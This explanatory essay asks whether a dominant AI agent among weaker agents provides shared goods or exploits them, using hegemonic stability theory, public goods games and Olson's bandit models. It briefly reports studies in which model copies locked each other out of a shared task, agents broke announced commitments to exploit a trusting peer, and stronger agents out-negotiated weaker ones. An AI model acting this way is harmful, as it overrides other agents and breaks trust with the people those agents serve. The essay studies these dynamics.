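# When one AI agent is far more capable than the rest: public goods or predation

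## What the question means and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Agents increasingly work alongside agents with different owners. For example, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent in an online market, agents from several companies edit the same codebase, and agents from a dozen research groups request shares of the same computing budget. In any of these settings, one agent may be far more capable than the rest because its owner has more money or a newer model, or because it alone has administrator rights. A mixed population is a group of interacting agents with unequal capabilities, and the dominant agent is the one that is much more capable than any other in the group.

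It isn't obvious how a dominant agent will use its position. It might maintain the tests that keep the shared code working, because it uses that code more than any other agent and would rather maintain them itself than go without. Or it might charge the others as much as they can bear, or crowd their jobs out of the queue. Scholars of world politics have long debated similar questions about powerful states. Hegemonic stability theory claims that a dominant state, or hegemon, keeps an international order working. Game Theory 101's *Hegemonic Provision of Public Goods* summarizes the usual reason, which is that the largest state gains most from goods that every state uses, so the cost seems small to it and the small states benefit for free.

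Whether a dominant agent benefits the group as a whole is a separate question from whether it leaves the weaker agents better off than they would have been without it, because either can be true without the other.

### Four kinds of asymmetry

A capability asymmetry is a lasting gap between agents, which can be in resources, productivity, strategic skill or force. Resources are money, computing time and the number of copies an owner can run at once. Productivity is how much an agent gets out of each unit of resources it spends. Strategic skill is how well it predicts, persuades, bargains with and deceives other agents. Force is the power to harm others without their consent, which in software can mean killing another agent's processes or revoking its access to a machine.

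An agent can gain power over others without being more skilled. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies were equally skilled, yet in many runs one of them ended the dispute by locking the others out. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort the gaps between users by whether they have an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. They argue that several limited agents may outperform a single more advanced one, particularly when the limited ones draw on different models or tools. Near-identical copies help much less, since their outputs overlap. The paper's measure of quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, such as a habit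 of bargaining aggressively, so an agent can be ahead on reasoning and still lack access to a database it needs.

These distinctions matter because people who write about dominance have different gaps in mind. Writers on dominant states mostly mean a gap in resources and force, such as a large economy and a large navy. Experimenters who pit AI models against each other mostly vary skill, by replacing a stronger model with a weaker one and leaving budgets and permissions unchanged. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, people whose agents ran on the stronger model got better deals, and the others did not notice. Applying a conclusion about dominant states to negotiating agents, or the reverse, therefore requires further argument.

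### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something everyone can use whether or not they paid, and one agent's use leaves no less of it for others. Examples include a published list of fraudulent sellers for the agents in a market and a bug fix in a library that everyone's code relies on. A good is excludable if those who do not pay can be shut out. Whoever controls a digital good can often decide whether it is excludable, for example by putting the list of fraudsters behind a password. So whether the weaker agents face a public good at all may depend on who controls access to it. A shared computing queue is open to anyone, but it is not a public good because each job takes up room that another job could have had.

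Free riding is using a public good without contributing to it. It is the standard case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how AI could make such dilemmas worse. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps the user, but if every diner's assistant did it, the booking system would become useless to everyone.

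Economists study free riding with the public goods game. There are $n$ players, each with an endowment $e$. All of them decide at the same moment how much to put into a common pool, and if player $i$ contributes $c_i$, its payoff, in the notation of *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), is

$$p_i = e - c_i + m(c_1 + \dots + c_n)$$

where $m$, the return that each player gets on every unit in the pool, lies strictly between $1/n$ and 1. Both limits do some work. Because $m$ is below 1, a player who puts in a unit gets back less than a unit, so it does better to keep the unit whatever the others do. Because $m$ is above $1/n$, that same unit pays out more than a unit across the whole group. Take four players with 10 each and $m = 0.5$. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20; if nobody contributes, each ends with 10. But a lone holdout among three full contributors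 ends with 25 while they get 15, and a lone contributor among three holdouts ends with 5.

Everybody in that game is alike, which makes it a poor model of a mixed population. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) treats a version in which player $i$ has its own contribution size $\alpha_i$ and its own multiplier $r_i$ (in the standard game the multiplier is the same for everyone and equals $mn$). The net cost to a player of contributing is then

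$$\delta_i = \alpha_i\left(1 - \frac{r_i}{n}\right)$$

and resources and productivity do quite different things in it. Making a player richer, so that $\alpha_i$ grows, only scales the cost up or down. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes 10 loses 5, and one who contributes 100 loses 50. Raise the multiplier above the number of players, though, and the sign flips: at a multiplier of 5, contributing 10 brings a net gain of 2.5 even if nobody else puts in anything. In this game wealth alone never turns a free rider into a provider. A high enough private return does.

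### A good that costs 10

Real public goods often have to be built whole or not at all, and they matter more to some users than to others. Suppose a security scanner for a shared codebase costs 10 to build. It is worth 12 to one large agent with a lot of code to protect, and 2 to each of three small agents. The small agents value it at only 6 in total, so they wouldn't build it themselves. The large agent would, and it can choose who pays.

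| Arrangement | Large agent nets | Each small agent nets | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the scanner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The large agent pays alone | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| The large agent charges each small agent a fee of 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The large agent forces 3 from each small agent | 11 | −1 | 8 |

The joint surplus is the total gain to all the agents from dealing with each other. Whenever someone builds the scanner and everyone uses it, the scanner is worth 18 to the four agents combined and costs 10, so the joint surplus is 8. Fees and levies only change how that 8 is divided. Total welfare is therefore the same under all these arrangements, and an experimenter who reports only the group's total earnings has not shown how the weak agents fared.

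The arrangements differ in what the large agent needs to bring them about. It can pay the whole cost itself if it has a large enough stake and the money. It can collect the fee only if it can shut out non-payers, since otherwise the small agents would decline to pay and use the scanner anyway. It can collect 3 for something worth 2 only by force or manipulation, since a small agent that it has talked into valuing the scanner at 4 will pay 3 willingly.

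The joint surplus stays at 8 only if collecting money costs nothing and nobody stops using the scanner. If the large agent charges small agents 3, those that judge the value correctly and are free to refuse will do so. The large agent then shuts them out, and the joint surplus drops from 8 to 2. Threats and resistance would also reduce the total. The example leaves out these losses to isolate the question of who gets what.

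### Better or worse off than what?

The baseline is what the weaker agents would have had if the dominant agent were absent. In the scanner example the baseline is 0, because the three small agents would have had no scanner. Extraction means taking an outsized share of the joint surplus while leaving the others no worse off than the baseline. The fee of 2 is a clear case, because the large agent takes the whole surplus of 8 and the small agents stay at 0. Predation means taking so much that the others end up below the baseline, as with the forced payment of 3.

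Predation is in principle easier to identify than extraction because it requires only a counterfactual, while extraction also requires a view of what a fair share would be. At a fee of 1, the large agent nets 5 and each small agent nets 1. People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether 5 out of 8 is outsized for the agent that put up the money.

Most of the difficulty, however, is in choosing the counterfactual. Instead of imagining a world without the dominant agent, one could compare the small agents' results with their outside option, which is what they would get if they refused to deal with it. This can be better or worse than the baseline. The large agent gains 2 from building the scanner purely for its own use, so it would build it anyway, and if it couldn't shut the others out, each would get 2 for free. Compared with that, even the fee of 2 makes them worse off.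 But if the large agent can punish refusal, the same method can make extortion look like a service, as it would with a protection racket. Suppose the large agent shuts out any small agent that refuses and also takes away computing time worth 2. Refusing then leaves a small agent at −2, while paying the fee of 3 leaves it at −1, so it pays and counts as better off.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this distinction precise in a bargaining model of humans and AI. The no-interaction baseline $b$ is what the humans had before AI. The disagreement point $d = (1-\delta)b$ is what they have left if bargaining fails, where $\delta$ is the fraction they lose through conflict or competition for land, energy and materials. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so when $\delta$ is large, an agreement can be peaceful, efficient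 and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met. The weaker side's consent is therefore poor evidence against predation when the stronger side can make refusal harmful. Mohseni writes about people facing AI systems, but the reasoning is ordinary bargaining theory and should apply equally to a weak agent facing a strong one.

A third comparison is with a population of equals. Suppose the scanner's total value of 18 is spread evenly over four agents, so that it is worth 4.5 to each and none will pay the cost of 10 alone. If the four split the cost, each pays 2.5 and nets 2, the same as the small agents got when the large agent paid for everything, so a fee of 2 looks harsh by comparison. If each waits for the others to pay, they all net 0, the same as the small agents got under the fee, and the fee looks harmless. Someone who defends dominance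 by pointing to the chaos it replaced and someone who attacks it by pointing to what free and equal agents could achieve may disagree only about whether the equals would have solved their social dilemma. The baseline in which the dominant agent is absent avoids assuming either answer, but we still have to work out what the remaining agents would have managed by themselves.

### Why the question arises now

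In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues reported through the Cooperative AI Foundation that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare. They sorted the ways such groups can fail into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should not, as in fixing prices). They argued that agents faithful to their owners could still come into conflict, because the owners' interests may diverge. They also warned that more powerful or more numerous agents might persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones in ways that regulation would struggle to capture, possibly leading to a world in which "might makes right". They noted in the same warning that some models perform better the more computing they use while answering, so an owner who pays more at the moment of use may get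 a more capable agent. This bears on the four kinds of asymmetry because an owner may be able to turn resources directly into skill.

Economists and AI researchers took up the same prospect later that year. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expected a vast, unplanned economy of agents to emerge, with too many transactions happening too fast for humans to oversee directly. They thought it could bring unprecedented coordination but also saw a risk of worse inequality. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expected agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper, but treated the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. By August 2026, Anthropic was saying that real-world dealings between agents were about to increase.

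Some early evidence shows how weaker agents fare. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites several studies in which the poorly equipped side of a negotiation between agents predictably lost. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had models from different developers play repeated games in which they publicly announced their moves. A single agent running Meta's Llama earned 0.82 on average among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among Claude agents it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. Llama behaved as if it took the announcements for commitments, and the others did not always honour them. A lone Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly what they did, so mixing models did not produce a gap by itself. The exploitation was strongest in Diners, a game about sharing a restaurant bill, and much milder in a public goods game, where the gap never exceeded 0.45.

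Those differences are large, but the lone Llama agent was a weak minority facing a stronger majority, which is not quite the same as a crowd facing one dominant agent. The gap of 2.60 also doesn't establish predation, because that depends on what the Llama agent would have earned with no stronger agents around. A group of trusting agents might do well or badly by itself.

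## Why the strongest agent might pay for a good that everyone uses

An agent can pay for a public good without caring about anyone else who uses it. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member gets only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution, so it usually contributes nothing. But sometimes one member "has an incentive to see that the collective good is provided" even if it has to provide it alone. Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, count projects like Linux as examples, because some contributors probably get more out of the software than they put into it.

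The condition is short. Let a good cost $C$ and be worth $v_i$ to member $i$. A member that pays for everything nets $v_i - C$, so it will pay alone if $v_i > C$. The group as a whole gains whenever the values add up to more than the cost. Trouble arises when

$$\max_i v_i < C < \sum_i v_i$$

because then the good is worth having and nobody will buy it alone.

In the scanner example, the scanner costs 10 and is worth 12 to the large agent, so the group is privileged. If there are instead four equal agents and the scanner is worth 4.5 to each, none will pay for it alone, and two that split the cost would lose 0.5 each. Three that split it would pay 3.33 and gain 1.17 each, while the fourth would get 4.5 for nothing. Once exactly three have agreed to pay, none of them can drop out without losing the scanner. Reaching that agreement is difficult because each agent would rather let the other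 three pay.

Wealth alone doesn't meet Olson's condition, just as it didn't turn free riders into providers in the public goods game with unequal players. An agent with an enormous budget but hardly any code to protect wouldn't build the scanner, although rich agents often have more to protect.

### Big allies and small ones

Most public goods can be supplied in different amounts, so we also need to ask how much the strongest member will buy. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) answered this question for military alliances, where the good is deterrence. If an alliance deters an attack on any member, all of them are safer, whoever paid for the weapons. Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs but place different values on defence.

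Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of defence costs 1, and that $q$ units are worth $8\sqrt{q}$ to Big and $4\sqrt{q}$ to Little. Each country buys until one more unit is worth only 1 to it. Alone, Big would buy 16 units and Little would buy 4. Once they are allied, Little has Big's 16 units for free. Another unit would be worth only 0.5 to Little, so it buys none. Big pays the full cost of 16 but gets only two thirds of the benefit.

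Little nets 16 from this arrangement, against the 4 it would have netted without Big. Big also nets 16, the same as it would have netted alone. Yet the alliance still has too little defence. Another unit would benefit both countries, but Big ignores Little's benefit when it decides how much to buy. Counting both countries' benefits, they should buy 36 units. A dominant member that pays out of self-interest therefore provides some of the good, but less than would be best for the group.

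This version is extreme because it ignores how spending affects what a country can still afford. Olson and Zeckhauser included that effect and found that the small ally usually pays something, though less than its share. They also described how free riding can stop in a desperate war, when a country may spend everything it can on defence whatever its allies do. Britain, for example, kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew.

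Olson and Zeckhauser argued that Big's size weakens its position when it tries to make Little pay. Big could threaten to withdraw its forces, but it values them more than Little does, so it would hurt itself most. Hard bargaining would also win Big only a small country's contribution, while Little stands to gain or lose a large country's. A treaty weakens Big's position further, because Big can no longer threaten to leave a stingy ally undefended.

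Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 figures for 14 NATO countries, every member except Iceland, which had no armed forces. If large members bear a disproportionate share of an alliance's costs, larger economies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49, significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was the main exception, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 and the second-highest rate, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser noted that forces a country wants for its own purposes can incidentally strengthen the alliance. Leaving Portugal out of their table raises the correlation to about 0.73.

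The percentages are decent support for the theory, but they cover only one year and a handful of countries, and they can't distinguish the theory from rival explanations. The United States had commitments all over the world in 1964 and might have spent much of the same money without any allies. In a way, that fits Olson's argument that a privileged member buys the good for its own benefit, but it also means the percentages don't show how much any country was paying to defend others.

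### Hegemonic stability theory as an argument

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, applied the idea to the world economy in a 1973 book on the Great Depression. He argued that a stable world economy needs exactly one stabilizer. In 1976, Stephen Krasner linked the openness of trade to the distribution of power among states. According to *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), the theory generalised from two cases, late Victorian Britain and the United States in the decades around 1950. The goods included open markets, sound international money and somebody to act in a crisis.

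Put as an argument, the theory needs four premises:

1. The good is public.
2. The dominant actor's own gain from the good covers the whole cost.
3. The others cannot provide the good together.
4. The dominant actor cannot do better by charging the others or shutting them out.

These premises imply that the good exists when there is a dominant actor and disappears when there isn't, and that the weaker actors are better off for having one around. Each premise supports a different part of this conclusion. The dominant actor will build the good if its own gain covers the cost. It is necessary because the others can't provide the good by themselves. The weak share in the good because it is public and the dominant actor gains more by keeping it public. An objection to one premise may therefore leave the rest of the theory intact, and much of the long dispute about the theory is easier to understand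 once one asks which conclusion each objection affects.

Snidal (1985) points out in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the theory's supporters had two different versions in mind. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays for the good and the others use it without contributing. In the coercive version, the hegemon uses its power to make them contribute, which is close to Robert Gilpin's view that dominant powers build institutions around their own interests. Both versions require that the good is public and that the other states can't act collectively. The four premises describe only the benevolent version, because the fourth doesn't hold if the hegemon can tax the others.

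### Is the good really public?

John Conybeare argued in 1984 that free trade is not a public good. According to *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1997), he argued that open trade is excludable because a country can use tariffs and quotas to shut out one country's goods while letting in everyone else's. He also argued that countries compete for the benefits of open trade, so one country's gain can come at another's expense.

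This seems right about trade as a technical matter, but excluding countries may be difficult even when it is possible. Hausken and Plümper placed an open economic order between a public and a private good, because somebody has to watch for violations and make the political decision to exclude. The political scientist Kenneth Oye went further and described some goods as public by design. Under most-favoured-nation rules, a tariff cut negotiated by two countries automatically applies to all the others in the system. Small countries can then free ride on the bargaining, and the large ones tolerate this because making separate deals with everyone would be more burdensome.

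In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Joanne Gowa (1989) partly defended the older theory because she thought its critics had overstated their case. Treating trade as a public good may be inaccurate, she argued, but it captures real obstacles to openness, such as states having different information and each state's best policy depending on what others do. She also observed that when enforcing an agreement takes resources, enforcement becomes a public good, even if the thing it protects is excludable. Her main complaint was that the theory left out politics, since states trade with no authority above them.

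For software agents, the point about enforcement may matter more than the original dispute. A scanner is easy to put behind a password, but tracking down an agent that submits malicious code to a shared library takes work, and everyone who uses the library benefits whether or not they helped.

### Could the others manage without it?

Critics have probably done the most damage to hegemonic stability theory's claim that weaker actors are helpless by themselves. Snidal used simple formal models to show that, contrary to the theory, a hegemon's decline may leave states collectively better off and with a better distribution of benefits. Hegemonic stability is then a special case of cooperation, the one that arises when collective action is impossible.

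The two Atlantises can illustrate how this could be true. Suppose the combined value of defence is still $12\sqrt{q}$, but is divided equally, so that $q$ units are worth $6\sqrt{q}$ to each country.

| Situation | Units of defence | Each country nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big and Little, no agreement | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Two equal countries, no agreement | 9 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Two equal countries that agree to share the cost | 36 | 18 | 36 |

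Two equals do worse than a hegemon and its free rider unless they can agree, in which case they do better and both gain. Big and Little could also reach 36 units by agreement, but they have less reason to. An agreement would add 4 to their joint total, compared with 9 for the equals, because Little already does well without one. A hegemon that provides a decent amount of the good can therefore weaken the motive to provide more.

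Hausken and Plümper developed the same idea in a model where each state chooses to be a hegemon, one of several leaders, or a follower that contributes nothing. As the dominant state becomes unwilling to provide the good alone, former free riders may benefit from contributing, and a few middle powers can replace it. However, several combinations of leaders are usually stable, and each state prefers one in which others contribute. They saw this struggle in the relations of Japan and the European Community with a declining United States. Shared leadership also requires more negotiation than leadership by one state.

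Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation could survive the hegemon's decline. States that expect to meet again have reason to keep their bargains, and institutions help by making it easier to negotiate and to spot cheating. Stone and colleagues read the institutions themselves as the public good that the hegemon provides, with cooperation coming later. Their example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty system that preceded the World Trade Organization. It could not enforce its rules, but it made clear what counted as a violation.

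If Keohane is right, a population may need a dominant member only for a while. If a capable agent writes a protocol for reporting fraud, the others can keep using it after that agent leaves. But they would still have to maintain the protocol and respond to reports, and some could start free riding again by leaving that work to the others.

### Why not charge?

Conybeare also denied that a hegemon would let others use the good for free. A country large enough to influence world prices can gain from a tariff at its trading partners' expense, so the most powerful state may have the greatest incentive to exploit the weaker ones. By analogy, the large agent in the scanner example nets 2 if it pays alone and 8 if it also collects three fees of 2, and Olson's condition does not rule out those fees.

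Gowa replied that hegemons have to consider the future, because a state that exploits its partners today may find that they avoid it later. Conybeare noted that heavy export taxes push customers towards substitutes, which should make a patient hegemon tax lightly, but he thought that a state whose customers could switch was not really a hegemon. Gowa found this unpersuasive, and it does look like an attempt to settle the matter by definition. Still, Conybeare's argument has some merit, because how gently a dominant actor behaves will depend on how easily the others can go elsewhere.

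It also matters how much the strongest agent would gain by acting selfishly. Gowa cites estimates of what nineteenth-century Britain lost by choosing free trade over the most profitable tariff. The highest is 4% of national income. Another is about 0.5% in the very short run, with a net gain once the tariff cuts that Britain's example encouraged abroad are included. If the loss was that small, forgoing the tariff would have taken very little restraint.

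### What power does in a repeated game

Stone and colleagues rebuilt the theory from the ground up, with a public good, states of different sizes and an indefinite future. In each round the hegemon, which is simply the largest state, names a coalition and a level of effort $a$, the same for each member. A state of size $w_i$ that makes this effort produces $w_i a^b$ of the good at a cost of $a^c$, where $b$ is below 1 and $c$ is above it. Its payoff is the total amount of the good from everyone, $Q$, less its own cost:

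$$\pi_i = Q - a^c$$

No state is larger than 1 and the least effort that does any good is 1, so $w_i a^b$ is always smaller than $a^c$. Any state that contributes alone therefore loses, even the hegemon. These assumptions rule out Olson's privileged group. The remaining question is whether the hegemon's size helps it get the cooperation it needs from the others.

A coalition that includes a hegemon mostly fails to keep its small members. If a member shirks, the coalition punishes it by stopping production for a fixed number of rounds. A small state is tempted to shirk because it bears the same burden as any other member but produces little. The threat deters it only if the hegemon would rather stop production completely than let the shirker go and carry on without it. The bigger the hegemon, the more it loses from a stop and the less it loses when one small contributor leaves. Small states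 can work out that the hegemon would carry on, so they leave and free ride. This is Big Atlantis's bargaining problem, stated as a condition in a formal model.

In the simulations, the other states had a combined size of 2. As the hegemon grew from 0.65 to 1, it got more intense cooperation from fewer partners. In worlds with many small states, the effort it demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while the combined size of its coalition fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The pattern was milder in worlds with fewer and more equal states, where the coalition shrank from 1.25 to 1.09.

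The hegemon can solve this problem in two ways. It can build an institution that detects shirking sooner, which brings small states back in. Only large hegemons find this worth the expense, because they are worse at holding a coalition together without it. Or the hegemon can pay to exclude non-contributors from the good. Everyone then contributes, because those outside get nothing. Above a certain size, the hegemon always prefers exclusion. Stone and colleagues concluded that cooperation after a hegemon's decline is not very puzzling, and that the harder question is why the United States built open institutions in 1945 when it could have discriminated. They argued that it needed strong allies against the Soviet Union.

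In this model, excluding free riders can be very good for the weak. With the parameters of the simulations and a hegemon of size 1, a small state that free rides on the shrunken coalition gets about 4 per round. If exclusion forces it and all the others to contribute, the model's formulas give it about 14, not counting the resources spent on exclusion, because the total amount of the good rises so much. Exclusion can raise everyone's payoff in this way when more contributions buy more of the good. In the scanner example, there is only one scanner to build, so a fee only moves money from the small agents to the large one. The hegemon in the model asks only for equal effort, but a real one with the power to exclude might well collect a fee for itself.

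Equal effort also makes large coalitions hard to hold together. Stone and colleagues acknowledged that a hegemon free to set a separate quota for each state could get everyone to participate. They ruled this out because governments find such bargaining slow and usually fall back on general formulas. Software agents may be able to negotiate separate quotas far faster than governments can, so it's doubtful that the trade-off between intense and broad cooperation would hold for them.

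### Privileged groups in the laboratory

Reuben and Riedl tested whether a person with a large enough stake in a public good actually pays for it. They put 81 people in Amsterdam into groups of three to play a public goods game for ten rounds. Everyone received 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a shared pool. In normal groups, each token in the pool paid 0.5 to every member. In privileged groups, it paid 1.5 to one member, chosen at random, and 0.5 to the other two. The favoured member earned more by contributing everything, whatever the others did, and the other two earned more by contributing nothing.

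Privileged groups contributed 26.0 tokens a round out of 60, about twice the 12.6 that normal groups contributed. Nearly all of the difference came from the favoured member, who gave 17.0 on average. The others gave 4.5 each, hardly more than the 4.2 given by people in normal groups. Olson's prediction therefore held up fairly well, and so did the prediction that the group would still fall short of the best total.

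The weaker members also benefited, earning 28.5 tokens a round compared with 22.1 for people in normal groups, where all members were equal. Without the favoured member, the two remaining people would each get 0.5 tokens for every token in the pool. Each token put in would pay out exactly one token in total, so the pair would average 20 a round whatever they contributed. The strong member's presence was therefore worth 8.5 tokens a round to each weak member.

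The favoured members gave 17 even though giving 20 would have earned them more. They tended to give less after rounds in which the others had given little, which Reuben and Riedl interpret as a way of disciplining free riders at their own expense. A purely self-interested member would not do that. People with a large stake in a good may still refuse to be the only ones paying for it, which slightly weakens the premise that private gain is enough to make them contribute.

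In other sessions the players could pay to punish each other, at a cost of one token for every three they destroyed. Normal groups contributed 47.2 tokens and privileged groups 37.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Weak members of privileged groups contributed more than before, but their earnings fell to 24.2, while the favoured member's rose from 42.0 to 52.4. The payoffs help to explain why punishment raised the weak members' contributions less than those of people in normal groups. If both weak members add a token, each pays 1 and gets 1 back while the favoured member collects 3, so the weak members had no common interest in contributing more. They still earned more than the baseline of 20, so by the definitions used here the strong member was not a predator, even if it took most of what the punishment produced.

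### When nobody gains enough to pay alone

Many groups with a strong member are not privileged, because even the strongest gets back less than it puts in. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out when cooperation can last in such groups. Player $i$ has an endowment $e_i$ and a productivity $r_i$, which is the factor that multiplies its contribution before all $n$ players share the pool equally. Productivity lies between 1 and $n$. After each round another follows with probability $\delta$. Full contribution by everyone can be an equilibrium if and only if, for every player with something to give,

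$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j e_j \;\ge\; \left(1-\frac{r_i}{n}\right)e_i$$

The left side is what player $i$ would lose in future if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what it saves now by keeping its endowment. If one player owns nearly everything, the others have too little to withhold to hurt it by retaliating, so the left side is close to zero for that player and the condition fails. This is how extreme inequality destroys cooperation in the model. Olson argued almost the reverse, that a lopsided group is lucky because its largest member doesn't need the others. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the largest member's private return from the good exceeds the cost. If it does, that member provides the good without needing the others, and if it doesn't, the member free rides because the others can't effectively retaliate.

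Cooperation can also survive more inequality when the richer player is the more productive one. In a two-player game that is very likely to continue, if both players have a productivity of 1.6, the richer player can have at most 4 times as much as the other before cooperation becomes impossible. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the other's is 1.3, the limit is 13 times. If those productivities are swapped, the limit is 2.7 times.

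Suppose that tokens are split 3 to 1, so that one player has 36 and the other 12, and that both contribute everything. When the rich player is the more productive, each ends up with 42. The poor player gains 30 and the rich one 6, so the dominant player is far from exploiting the weaker one. When the poor player is the more productive, each ends up with 34.8, which is less than the 36 the rich player would have kept by not taking part.

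Hauser and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with pairs of people and five combinations of equal and unequal endowments and productivities. Pairs in which the richer player was also more productive made the largest gains. Most of these richer players gave the same fraction of their endowment as their partner did, which meant putting in three times as many tokens. When the richer player was less productive, many gave only the same number of tokens as their partner, and contributions were substantially lower.

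Seven years later, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated the result in a much larger study, with more than 1,600 participants and 16 versions of the game. In pairs where the pool paid out in proportion to contributions, people gave about 70% of their endowments when the rich player was the productive one and about 55% when the poor player was. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds in the first case and 18.3% in the second. In groups of four, the amounts given did not differ much, but groups whose rich members were the productive ones still gained the most.

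The advantage disappeared when the good was all or nothing, like the scanner, and nobody got anything unless contributions reached a threshold. Pairs with unequal endowments reached it less often and earned less than equal pairs, regardless of which player was more productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the players disagreed about what was fair, since the rich may think everyone should give the same amount and the poor may think everyone should give the same share of their endowment. In a fair number of pairs with a rich and productive player, that player paid for everything, much as Olson would have expected.

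Equals may be able to provide a public good together, and making one agent rich may not make it a reliable provider. Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, found that giving more to productive players raises the group's welfare, but that a group should be less unequal if it also wants its cooperation to be resilient. The survey of earlier experiments in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports that the rich often give a smaller fraction of their wealth than the poor do.

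### When the gap is one of skill

Nearly all of this concerns actors that are richer, more productive or more interested in the good than the rest. An AI agent may surpass the others only in strategic skill, and have the same budget and no more use for the scanner than they do. The argument that it would pay for the good then looks much weaker.

Skill at bargaining doesn't make the scanner worth more to its owner. If the scanner is worth 4.5 to every agent and costs 10, even the best bargainer won't pay for it alone. But an agent skilled enough at building to write the scanner for 4 would satisfy Olson's condition, because its cost would be below the 4.5 it gains. This is an advantage in productivity, which need not come with skill at bargaining. A model that writes excellent code could be a poor negotiator, or the reverse.

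A group can also do without a skilled agent more easily than without a rich one. When one agent holds most of the wealth, the others may be unable to raise the 10 needed for the scanner. When one agent is only more skilled, the others still have their own resources, and any three with 4.5 at stake can pay for the scanner if they agree to. They might find it hard to agree, and a strategically skilled agent could help. Olson wrote of leaders who bring a group to a bargain because the others trust or fear them, because they can tell who is bluffing, or because they save everyone time. Hausken and Plümper quote this passage along with its caveat that in a large group, no such leader can get the best amount of the good through voluntary deals. In a small group of agents, a good organiser might be more useful than a rich agent that pays for the good.

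The premise weakened most is that the dominant actor can't do better by charging. Big Atlantis was a poor bargainer because it needed the good so badly that its threats weren't credible. An agent with an ordinary stake can abandon a half-built scanner at no greater loss than anyone else, so it can judge what each of the others would pay and ask for just under that. Whether the good is open to all still depends on who controls access to it, which skill alone doesn't decide. But if the skilled agent gets that control, Olson's argument offers little reason for it to let the others in for free.

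## Why the strongest agent might tax, plunder or ignore the others

Olson's privileged member pays for a public good because it profits from doing so, and the same motive would lead it to charge the others if it could. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked where self-interest leads when the strongest actor's advantage is in force. He got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country, taxed it heavily and kept much of the money. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing other bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously while the bandits soon left.

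### Roving and stationary bandits

A roving bandit steals whatever he finds and moves on. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit stays, keeps rival thieves out and takes a regular share of what his subjects produce. Because they keep the rest, they have a reason to work, and he collects more than he could by looting. He will also pay for roads or irrigation if they increase the output he taxes. Olson thought that governments of large populations normally began this way, and that no large society had ever secured order through an agreement among its members.

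McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, presented a formal model of this bandit, which they had first published in 1996. A simple example shows why he limits his theft. Suppose that untaxed subjects produce 100, and that their output falls to $100(1-t)$ at a tax rate of $t$. The ruler's revenue is then

$$R = 100\,t(1-t)$$

which peaks at 25 when $t = 0.5$. Now suppose that a public good costing 10 would raise the 100 to 160.

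| Situation | Output | Ruler nets | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Tax of 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Tax of 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Tax of 50%, with the public good | 80 | 30 | 40 |

The ruler provides the good because it raises his net revenue from 25 to 30, and his subjects gain even more. But like Big Atlantis, he provides too little. He would turn down a good that costs 10 and raises the 100 to 130, because at a tax of half it would add 15 to output but only 7.5 to his revenue. Olson's rule is that a ruler who gets a share of any increase in output stops spending when the last unit spent adds the reciprocal of that share to output. With a half share, he stops when the last unit adds 2, and with a third, he stops when it adds 3.

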